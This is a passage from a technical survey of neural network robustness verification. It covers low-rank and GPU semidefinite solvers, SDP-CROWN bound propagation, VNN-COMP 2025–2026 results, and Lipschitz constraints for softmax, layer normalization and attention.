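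General-purpose first-order solvers can fail less visibly because they don't include the correction. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, SCS returned 7.38, below the interior-point solver's optimum of 7.43. Valid multipliers cannot give a value below the optimum, so if the interior-point result is accurate, the SCS value is not a proven bound. LipDiff with exact eigenvalues returned 7.51.

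### Replacing the matrix with a thin factor

In 2003, Burer and Monteiro proposed writing the moment matrix as $X = UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't need to enforce that constraint. For 1,000 rows and $r = 10$, the solver works with 10,000 numbers instead of 500,500.

The price is that the problem is no longer convex, and a solver can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. In the small network's relaxation, each row of $U$ has length 1. With $r = 1$, each row is either 1 or −1 and cannot change gradually, so a solver that starts at $(1,1,1)$ is stuck there with an objective of 1. With $r = 2$ the rows are unit vectors in a plane. Turning the second one by an angle $\theta$ changes the objective to

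$$\tfrac14(10 - 6\cos\theta) ,$$

which rises steadily from 1 to the true maximum of 4 at $\theta = 180°$. The extra column has turned a dead end into a point with a way out.

The dual variables show whether a stopping point is globally optimal. At a stationary point, they must satisfy $(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C)U = 0$. At $(1,1,1)$ this gives $\kappa = (1,-0.5,0.5)$, and $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C$ has an eigenvalue of −1.15, whose eigenvector gives the direction of escape. At $(1,-1,1)$ it gives $\kappa = (2,1,1)$, the exact certificate found earlier. The proof always comes from $\kappa$ and the eigenvalue correction, not from the objective value at the stopping point.

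In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) turn this into a verification algorithm. They solve the factored problem with a standard nonlinear solver, set negative multipliers for inequality constraints to zero, and compute the smallest eigenvalue. If it is too negative, they add a column to $U$, move along the corresponding eigenvector, and solve again. In their experiments, 10 columns were enough to reduce the duality gap to $10^{-8}$.

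Guaranteeing that the solver reaches the global optimum can require on the order of $\sqrt n$ columns for a matrix with $n$ rows, and counterexamples exist just below that threshold. Using that many columns would remove much of the saving. The theory also assumes that the solver does not stop at a point where a neuron's input is exactly zero, because ReLU has a corner there. If either condition fails, the corrected bound is still valid but may be loose.

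Chiu and Zhang tested MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, measuring perturbations by Euclidean distance. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000, with the average time per image on a laptop:

| Training, radius | Attack limit | Low-rank SDP | With tighter neuron bounds | α,β-CROWN | Best linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 757 (28 s) | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
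| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 392 (20 s) | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 187 (30 s) | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branching, which splits the problem into cases, and had a limit of 300 seconds. At radius 1.0, the low-rank method left only 12 images undecided with the tighter neuron bounds. The comparison predates SDP-CROWN, which brings semidefinite information into linear bound propagation.

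Zhang and colleagues use two columns for the doubly non-negative relaxation, whose sign conditions complicate the dual check. Several sets of multipliers can belong to the same stationary point, and the solver may return one that fails the eigenvalue test even though the point is globally optimal. They therefore maximize the smallest eigenvalue over the valid sets to find one that passes. In their timing test, the factored solver's time grew linearly with the network's size parameter, while the interior-point solver's grew cubically. The search for a certificate is also a semidefinite problem, so the solver's time is only part of the total computation time.

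### Solvers for graphics processors

Factored problems suit GPUs because most of the work is simple operations on long, thin matrices. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that the solver cuLoRADS handled certain SDPs with 170 million rows within minutes. The full matrix would take about 230 petabytes in double precision, while a factor with ten columns takes 14 gigabytes. According to *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* (2025), cuLoRADS first runs an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds penalties for violated constraints, and then uses the result to start a second phase, which the overview identifies as ADMM. SketchyCGAL instead compresses the matrix into a small random sketch and recovers a low-rank approximation from it.

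Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) report similar sizes in *cuHALLaR*. Their largest instances included phase retrieval (recovering a signal from magnitudes alone) with dimensions up to 3.2 million and problems on graphs with 8.4 million vertices. cuHALLaR was up to 135 times as fast as existing solvers on the graph problems. *A User Manual for cuHALLaR* (2025) describes a Julia interface that accepts the standard SDPA file format and a format for data that combine sparse and low-rank parts.

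Speed on these benchmarks may not carry over to neural networks. The cuHALLaR experiments cover stable sets in graphs, matrix completion and phase retrieval, and none involves a network's weight matrices or the several inequalities that each ReLU adds. Certification also needs dual variables accurate enough for the eigenvalue correction. With a million scaled neurons, a violation of $10^{-6}$ would raise the bound by 1, which may exceed the margin to be certified. The correction also requires a bounded trace, so *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method for SDPs with Unbounded Feasible Regions* (2026) would need an additional argument such as LipDiff's before its answers could serve as certificates.

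### Slow convergence

An interior-point method reaches an error of $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. A subgradient method like LipDiff's needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so each additional correct digit takes about 100 times as many iterations. Wang and colleagues argue that an error of 0.1 or 0.01 is good enough for a Lipschitz bound, which is reasonable when the bound is around 10.

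Bad scaling makes convergence even slower. In early SDP-FO experiments, some multipliers had gradients around 1,000 but final values around 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues had to cut the step size for these multipliers tenfold and use optimizers that adapt the step for each variable. Even so, SDP-FO ran up to 60,000 steps on convolutional MNIST networks and 150,000 on CIFAR-10. In LipDiff, the coefficients $c_{kj}$ can become very large. After nine layers of norm 2, each contains a factor of $4^9$, or about 262,000, which multiplies any remaining violation.

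Losing strict feasibility stops interior-point solvers on deep networks, but a corrected bound remains valid. If no finite multipliers are optimal, though, the bound keeps improving slowly as the multipliers grow.

### The eigenvalue has to be rigorous

The Lanczos algorithm approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so it underestimates the violation and makes the correction too small. On the 10,000-neuron CIFAR-10 network, exact eigenvalues raised SDP-FO's bounds by 0.14 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.60 between the bounds and the attack. A final exact computation is therefore essential. The exact computation took 5 minutes on this network, while Lanczos took 0.1 seconds. On the decoder, the exact computation took 2 hours.

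For the convolutional part of AlexNet, the matrix alone would occupy 158 gigabytes in double precision, and Wang and colleagues could not compute its exact eigenvalues. But a certificate needs only a verified bound on the eigenvalue. One can add a small allowance to the Lanczos estimate, correct the multipliers by the total, and test whether the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite. The test can eliminate one layer at a time, as ECLipsE does, and the layers here have 32,448, 64,896 and 43,264 rows. By a rough count, it would take $5\times10^{14}$ operations, or under ten minutes at a trillion per second, and less than 100 gigabytes of memory. If the rounding errors are also bounded, a successful test would prove that the corrected AlexNet estimate is a valid bound.

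### One program per image and per class

A Lipschitz bound holds for every input, so LipDiff has to run only once for each output of interest. SDP-FO and the low-rank method have to run again for every image. At the maximum of 3 hours, 10,000 images would take one GPU more than three years, and each image may need a separate program for every wrong class. At Chiu and Zhang's average of 47 seconds per image, the same number of images would take five and a half days, for a network with only 200 hidden neurons.

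Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, remove the repetition over classes. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_j$ the score of a wrong one, they minimize

$$z_y - \sum_{j\ne y}\beta_jz_j, \qquad \beta_j\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{j\ne y}\beta_j = 1 .$$

The variables $\beta_j$ select the wrong class with the lowest margin, so the exact minimum equals that margin. A nonnegative lower bound on this minimum certifies the image against every wrong class at once, so a dataset with 1,000 classes needs one program per image instead of 999.

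In the semidefinite relaxation, each $\beta_j$ can be fractional, so a single class no longer has to be selected. Without further constraints, the combined bound cannot be better than the worst of the separate ones, since the combined program contains each separate program as the case $\beta_j = 1$. Boyer and colleagues therefore add inequalities that link the selection to the scores, for example based on the fact that the selected class should have the highest score among the wrong ones. Running a single program also leaves more time for such constraints.

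Two steps reduce the program's size. The first leaves out any wrong class whose highest possible score is below another wrong class's lowest possible score. The second removes every neuron that is always off or always on within the permitted region. An always-on neuron is a linear function of the layer before it, so removing it links layers that chordal splitting had separated. Additional constraints make up for the missing products.

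Boyer and colleagues report that solving one program per image is significantly faster. The speed-up may be smaller with very many classes, because the selection variables enlarge the last block of the matrix. Their formulation also has four inequalities for each pair of a selection variable and a class score, or about 4 million for 1,000 classes if no class can be removed beforehand.

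## Linear bound propagation tightened by semidefinite programs

Even the fastest of these solvers runs far more slowly than bound propagation, the method behind most practical verifiers. Bound propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through a network one layer at a time and handles networks with millions of weights. But its bounds become very loose when the permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of the lost tightness by solving the SDP for one layer analytically and adding the resulting formula to the propagation.

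### One backward pass

Take a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output then lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that encloses ReLU, and the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. If $z$ cannot change sign, ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation.

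Linear bound propagation bounds a network's output from above by working backward from the output's weights on the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU with a linear upper bound if its weight is positive and a linear lower bound if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the layer's inputs, and multiplying by the weight matrix turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these steps gives a linear function of the network's input, which has a simple formula for its maximum over a box or a ball.

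The earlier two-neuron example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with inputs between −1 and 1, needs only one step. Each neuron's input $z$ lies between −2 and 2, so its output is at most $z/2 + 1$. When the two bounds are added, $x_2$ cancels and leaves $x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3, the same bound the triangles gave. Interval arithmetic gives 4 because it keeps only each neuron's range, so $x_2$ cannot cancel.

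One pass takes about as much computation as a backward pass in training. The method also needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, which it finds by starting a similar pass from each one. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, these passes take about $4.5\times10^{10}$ multiplications, all in matrix products that suit GPUs. The general estimate for one interior-point iteration on LipSDP at this size is $10^{16}$ operations.

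Several programs refine the basic pass, CROWN. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient steps, and its bound is valid no matter when it stops. β-CROWN also branches on whether chosen neurons are on or off. BICCOS adds linear constraints inferred from the branches already examined.

### A ball inside a box

The triangles use only the range of each neuron, so they allow every combination of values within those ranges. If the inputs to $n$ neurons form a ball of radius $\rho$, the triangles replace it with a box whose corners lie $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

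The sum of $n$ ReLUs over a ball centred at zero shows the effect on the bound. The true maximum is $\rho\sqrt n$, reached when all inputs are equal. Each input lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, so the upper lines add up to

$$\tfrac12\sum_i z_i + \tfrac12 n\rho .$$

On the ball, the first term is at most $\tfrac12\rho\sqrt n$, so the bound is $(1+\sqrt n)/2$ times the true maximum, or about 50 times for 10,000 neurons. All the excess comes from the constant term, which could be $\tfrac12\rho\sqrt n$ instead of $\tfrac12 n\rho$. α-CROWN cannot reduce this term, because every weight is positive and only the lower lines have adjustable slopes. Branching works when few neurons can switch, but Chiu and colleagues point out that it can fail completely for larger perturbations.

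### From the SDP to a formula

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from the ordinary pass and computes a better constant. Suppose the layer's inputs $z$ lie within $\rho$ of a centre $\hat z$. For given output weights $c$ and slopes $g$, the best constant in a lower bound is

$$\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le\rho}\; c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - g^\top z .$$

We can write each input as $z_i = u_i - v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are nonnegative and $u_iv_i = 0$, much as Brown and colleagues do. The ball constraint then contains the squares of these variables but no products of variables from different neurons, so the semidefinite relaxation needs only a $3\times3$ matrix for each neuron instead of one matrix with about $n^2$ entries. Only the ball constraint, which limits a sum over all neurons, links these small matrices.

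The dual has a multiplier $\lambda$ for the ball and a number $\mu_i$ for each neuron. After eliminating the multipliers for the sign constraints, it is

$$\max_{\lambda,\mu}\; -\tfrac12\Big(\lambda(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|^2)+\sum_i\mu_i\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\mu_i \ge \phi_i^2 ,$$

$$\phi_i = \min\{\,c_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\;\; g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\;\; 0\,\} .$$

The best choice of $\mu_i$ is $\phi_i^2/\lambda$, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only unknown. The theorem states that for any slopes $g$ and any $\lambda > 0$,

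$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\ge\; g^\top z - \tfrac12\Big(\lambda(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|^2)+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_i\phi_i^2\Big) \quad\text{throughout the ball.}$$

We can check this without matrices, using the S-procedure. Inside the ball, $\tfrac\lambda2(\|z-\hat z\|^2-\rho^2)$ is never positive, so adding it to $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-g^\top z$ never raises the value. The result splits into one function per neuron, made of two half-parabolas that meet at zero. Apart from a constant, the lowest value of each function is $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$, and adding these values gives the formula.

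Each layer gets one extra parameter $\lambda$, which the program adjusts together with the slopes $\alpha$. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the bound doesn't need the eigenvalue correction that SDP-FO and LipDiff require.

### When the gain reaches √n

If the ball is centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ gives the constant

$$-\rho\,\|\min\{c-g,\,g,\,0\}\|_2 ,$$

and Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger constant is valid for those slopes. Ordinary propagation gives $-\rho$ times the sum of the same entries' absolute values. A sum of absolute values can exceed the Euclidean length by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$, which is the largest possible gain in the constant.

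For the sum of $n$ ReLUs, the new constant makes the whole bound exact. It also makes the bound exact in the two-neuron example if the network's inputs lie in the unit disc instead of the square. The neurons' inputs then lie in a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, and the bound falls from $x_1+\sqrt2$ to $x_1+1$. The new bound has a maximum of 2, which the function attains.

If the centre is not zero, the formula can be worse than the line it replaces. For example, a neuron whose input lies between 1 and 3 is always on, so ordinary propagation represents it exactly with a constant of 0, but with $c = g = -1$, the best constant from the formula is −0.125. Both constants are valid, so a program can keep the larger one. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, the formula's constants were better on average for all three networks.

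For deeper layers, the formula also needs a ball that contains the layer's inputs. SDP-CROWN computes the radius by multiplying $\rho$ by the spectral norms of the earlier weight matrices, as the product bound does. On an ordinary deep network, this ball could be thousands of times too large. Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to have a small product bound, and their results apply to such networks.

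### Results on 65,000 neurons

The largest test network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The table gives the share of 200 CIFAR-10 images that each method verified on one V100 GPU. Changes to each image were permitted up to a Euclidean length of 8/255, which is the length of changing a single colour value by 8 of its 255 steps.

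| Method | Verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Product bound | 47.5% | 1.2 s for all images |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | – |

On an MNIST network with about 49,000 neurons, the product bound verified 77 percent of images and SDP-CROWN verified 79.5 percent. The attack limit was 84 percent, so SDP-CROWN closed about 36 percent of the gap between the product bound and that limit. The product bound does well here because the training was designed to keep it small.

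Chiu and colleagues call earlier SDP methods computationally prohibitive above 10,000 neurons, although SDP-FO had already run on networks with twice that many. It was slow, however, and its bounds were loose.

Chiu and colleagues could compare SDP-CROWN with a full semidefinite relaxation on only one network, an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At radius 1, attacks showed that at most 54 percent of images could be verified. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver verified 53 percent in about 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5 percent in 2.5 seconds per image. The product bound reached 29 percent, LipSDP 30.5 percent, and branching with additional linear constraints 41 percent in 173 seconds. Chiu and colleagues describe SDP-CROWN as approaching the tightness of full SDPs, but this comparison doesn't support that. SDP-CROWN's formula captures how a ball jointly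 limits a layer's inputs, but it omits most of the products between neurons that a full relaxation contains.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) attributes SDP-CROWN's success to benchmarks on which even spectral norms give informative bounds. It proposes a method intended for networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. The method keeps the backward pass and adds constraints that express a layer's inputs as an affine image of an earlier set, meaning that set after a matrix multiplication and a shift.

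### Spreading the computation over several GPUs

Bound propagation requires the network's weights and coefficient matrices to fit in GPU memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques from large-model training and tested them on two 48 GB GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons (about 1.07 billion weights), it reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, this implementation uses interval arithmetic for some neuron ranges to avoid extra communication, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them much looser. In tests on small MNIST networks of three depths, the bounds moved by up to 5.6 in the middle one and by up to 792 in the deepest.

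Fully sharded data parallelism stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only while a layer needs it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 percent for four layers of 8,192 neurons and by 39 percent for eight layers of 4,096.

Neither figure applies to verification with branching, where the program stores a separate set of slopes for every open case. On an MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. SDP-CROWN's one parameter per layer takes negligible memory compared with the slopes.

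### What the best verifiers can do

The annual neural network verification competition runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that GPU-based bound propagation with branching again performed best. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6.

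α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. These are its results on some of the image classifiers:

| Networks | Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

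The number of weights is a poor predictor of difficulty. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformers are small but hard because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. The time limit was 100 seconds per problem for the last three rows and averaged 20 minutes for VGG16.

The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain why it did so much better than the competition's winner. The benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The competition does not yet require tools to supply checkable proofs, although its organisers call this a long-term goal.

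None of the thirteen tools' descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. SDP-CROWN's 73 seconds per image would fit within a 100-second limit, but most of the competition's problems allow each input to vary within its own range, so the permitted set is already a box. Enclosing that box in a ball would multiply its radius by $\sqrt n$. SDP-CROWN was designed to avoid the same loss when a ball is enclosed in a box.

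## Softmax, normalization and attention as quadratic constraints

The 2026 verification competition showed that even small transformers are hard to verify. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, represents a text or an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each of its blocks contains attention, through which tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Slope constraints like LipSDP's can describe the feed-forward part. Softmax and layer normalization need their own constraints, which are very similar to ReLU's. Attention also multiplies tokens by each other, and no constraint limits how much a product can change unless its factors are bounded.

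### Softmax

Softmax turns $n$ scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\sigma_j(s) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

The softmax function $\sigma$ is the gradient of log-sum-exp, the convex function $\log\sum_l e^{s_l}$, so its Jacobian is symmetric and positive semidefinite. With $a = \sigma(s)$, the Jacobian is $J = \mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$. The absolute values in column $j$ add up to $2a_j(1-a_j)$, which is at most 1/2. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest such sum, so all eigenvalues of $J$ lie between 0 and 1/2.

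*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that 1/2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for softmax in every $p$-norm and that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers used 1, and one claimed 1/4. In the Euclidean norm, the local Lipschitz constant comes close to 1/2 when two scores share almost all the weight equally.

Let $p$ be the change in the scores between two runs and $q$ the change in the weights. Averaging $J$ along the straight line between the two sets of scores gives a matrix $\bar J$ with $q = \bar Jp$ and eigenvalues in the same range. Since $\mu \ge 2\mu^2$ for every $\mu$ between 0 and 1/2,

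$$p^\top q \ge 2\|q\|^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q^\top(p - 2q) \ge 0 .$$

This constraint has the same form as ReLU's, $q(p-q) \ge 0$, but it is summed over all the scores, and individual terms can be negative. For example, if only the second of two scores rises, then $p_1 = 0$ and the first weight falls, so $q_1(p_1-2q_1) = -2q_1^2 < 0$. The S-procedure can therefore use only one multiplier for the whole softmax, whereas LipSDP has one for every neuron.

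Because the weights always sum to 1, their changes satisfy $\mathbf 1^\top q = 0$. The program can multiply this equation by any linear expression in $p$ and $q$ and add the result with either sign. The equation captures that softmax weights do not change when all scores rise by the same amount. If 100 scores all rise by 1, the first constraint alone would allow every weight to rise by 1/2. With the equation added, $p^\top q$ is zero, so the first constraint forces $q$ to be zero.

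For two scores, the constraints together are equivalent to the usual description of a sigmoid, that the logistic function has slopes between 0 and 1/4. For many scores they are much looser. Suppose half of 100 scores rise by 1 and the other half fall by 1. The constraints then allow a $q$ of length 5. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score change. Here that bound is 1, so the true length of $q$ is at most 0.71. The excess grows like $\sqrt n$, because the constraints allow a gain of 1/2 in almost every direction at once, while the eigenvalues of $J$ add up to less than 1.

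Knowing the attention weights approximately can tighten the constraint. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest eigenvalue of $J$ by $a_{(1)}(1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)})$, where $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. The bound is 0.135 when these weights are 0.9 and 0.05, and 0.01 when there are 100 equal weights. If the largest eigenvalue is at most $\mu$ throughout a convex set of scores, then $q^\top(\mu p - q) \ge 0$ for any two runs whose scores stay in that set.

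### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned gain and bias. Before that last step it computes

$$f(x) = \frac{Px}{\sqrt{\|Px\|^2/d + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where the matrix $P$ removes the mean and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Differentiation shows that $f$ is the gradient of

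$$\phi(x) = d\,\sqrt{\|Px\|^2/d + \varepsilon} .$$

This function is $d$ times the length of the vector $(Px/\sqrt d,\ \sqrt\varepsilon)$, so it is convex. With $v = \|Px\|^2/d$ for the variance of the coordinates, its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}\left(P - \frac{Px\,x^\top P}{d\,(v+\varepsilon)}\right) .$$

The eigenvalue is zero for a shift of all coordinates together, $\varepsilon/(v+\varepsilon)^{3/2}$ along $Px$, and $1/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ in every other direction. None of these exceeds $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The argument used for softmax then gives

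$$q^\top(p - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,q) \ge 0, \qquad \mathbf 1^\top q = 0 .$$

The gain is a known diagonal matrix, so it belongs to the plant, and the bias cancels in the difference between two runs. RMSNorm, a simpler variant found in many recent language models, satisfies the same inequality but not the equation on the sum, because it does not subtract the mean.

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization has a Lipschitz constant of 316. It reaches this value only where all coordinates of the token are equal. The largest gain is about 10 at a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 at a standard deviation of 1. A global certificate must still allow for 316 at every normalization. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks, has two normalizations per block. After each one, the block applies further operations and adds the result to its input. If those operations had a Lipschitz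 constant of only 1, the product bound over the 24 steps would be $317^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$.

A local bound avoids nearly all of this excess. Within a ball of radius $\rho$, the standard deviation can fall by at most $\rho/\sqrt d$. A token with 768 coordinates, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. In a ball whose radius is 1 percent of that length, the standard deviation stays above 0.99 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.01. The constraint is still loose in one direction, because making $Px$ 1 percent longer hardly changes the output, but the inequality allows a change of about 1 percent.

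Before the gain is applied, the output of a normalization also has Euclidean norm at most $\sqrt d$ for any input. Attention in a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant only because normalization bounds its inputs.

### Attention without bounded inputs

An attention head computes the output at position $i$ by comparing that position's token, the query, with the tokens $z_j$ at the positions it can read, called the keys:

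$$s_j = z_i^\top Mz_j, \qquad a = \sigma(s), \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_jNz_j .$$

The matrices $M$ and $N$ are fixed after training. The head multiplies the query by each key, and then each weight by what the head reads from that key, its value $Nz_j$. For any product of two numbers, the change between two runs is

$$x'y' - xy = \bar x\,(y'-y) + \bar y\,(x'-x) ,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages over the two runs. The effect of a change in $y$ therefore depends on the size of $x$. LipSDP's matrix contains only increments, so it has no entry for that size.

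Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that attention of this kind has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score is $\alpha x_ix_j$. If $x_i = 0$, all scores are zero and the head averages the $n$ tokens. The derivative of its output with respect to $x_i$ is then

$$\frac1n + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n) .$$

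For the three tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$ with $\alpha = 1$, this is 67 at $t = 10$ and 6,667 at $t = 100$. Slightly increasing the first token shifts attention towards $t$, and the output moves more when the other two tokens are farther apart. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not prevent this. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant because it scores by distance instead of by dot product, but it is a different function from the attention in standard models.

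### Lipschitz bounds on normalized tokens

If no token is longer than $R$, a bound exists. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a head with $n$ tokens is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|N\|\,\sqrt{\|M\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n} ,$$

which grows like $\sqrt n$. Some growth is unavoidable. If most positions attend to the same token, moving that token by 1 moves most of the $n$ outputs by about $\|N\|$ each, and the length of their combined change is of order $\sqrt n$. When each position can read only itself and earlier positions, as in models that generate text, the bound has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$.

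The upper bound grows at the right rate, but its constant may be far too large. Suppose $M$ is symmetric with norm 1, $N$ is the identity, $n$ is 1,000 and $R^2$ is 768. The upper bound is then about 84,000, while the lower bound proved by Castin and colleagues is about 32. Looseness in the upper bound explains only part of this gap, because they also show that some inputs have a local Lipschitz constant that grows like $R^2$. A second upper bound, from a limit with infinitely many tokens, does not depend on $n$ but contains the factor $e^{2\|M\|R^2}$, so it is useless for tokens of this norm.

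On real text, Castin and colleagues found that the constant grew more slowly, close to $n^{1/4}$, in BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2. It grew like $\sqrt n$ on inputs they constructed as worst cases. In the trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the normalized tokens had larger norms in longer texts.

Yudin and colleagues take the attention pattern into account. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $X$ the matrix of tokens, the derivative of a head has norm at most

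$$\|N\|\Big(\|A\| + 2\|X\|^2\|M\|\max_i\|J_i\|\Big) ,$$

where $J_i$ is the softmax derivative at position $i$. The second term is small if every position attends almost entirely to one token or almost equally to all of them. "Small" is relative, however, because $\|X\|^2$ is at least the squared length of the longest token. With weights of 0.98 and 0.01 on the top two keys, $\|J_i\|$ is at most 0.03, but multiplying by $2 \times 768$ still gives 45 if $\|M\| = 1$. The bound also holds only at the input where one evaluates it. A certificate needs its maximum over a whole region, and somewhere in that region the attention may be less favourable.

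### When only score intervals are known

Verification can avoid Lipschitz constants by bounding the output directly. A verifier such as CROWN finds an interval for each score and then bounds a weighted average $\sum_j a_jh_j$, where $h_j$ is the contribution of key $j$'s value to the output of interest. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves the second step exactly for fixed $h_j$.

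If every score except $s_j$ is fixed, the average is $(h_jy + A)/(y + D)$, where $y = e^{s_j}$ and $A$ and $D$ are constants. This expression is monotone in $y$, so the maximum occurs with every score at an end of its interval. At the maximum, the keys with the largest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the $n$ keys are sorted by value, there are only $n+1$ possible cutoffs to check, instead of $2^n$ combinations of scores. For example, with values 2, 1 and 0 and all scores between −1 and 1, raising the scores of no keys, the first, the first two or all three gives averages of 1, 1.68, 1.40 and 1, so the maximum is 1.68.

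Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this step into a verifier and tested it on small attention networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST images. With 16 tokens per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03, it certified 77.8 percent of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3 percent for CROWN. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it certified 12.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for CROWN. They also tested complete blocks with a feed-forward part on Fashion-MNIST, where taking the better of the two bounds for each wrong class raised the certified share from 5.6 to 14.0 percent. They computed these figures in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and did not bound the rounding errors.

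No method that receives only the intervals and the numbers $h_j$ can do better, so any further improvement has to use the connection between scores and values. A two-key example shows how much that connection can matter. Let the first key move by $u$, between −0.1 and 0.1, so that its score is $u$ and its value is $1-u$. The second key has score 0 and value 0. The output is

$$\frac{e^u}{1+e^u}\,(1-u) ,$$

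which varies between 0.472 and 0.523. A bound from intervals combines the highest score with the highest value, although no input has both, and gives 0.577. Its error of 0.055 is larger than the whole range of the output. Shrinking the perturbation tenfold shrinks both numbers about tenfold, so the bound remains just as poor relative to what the output can do.

### Where the difficulty lies

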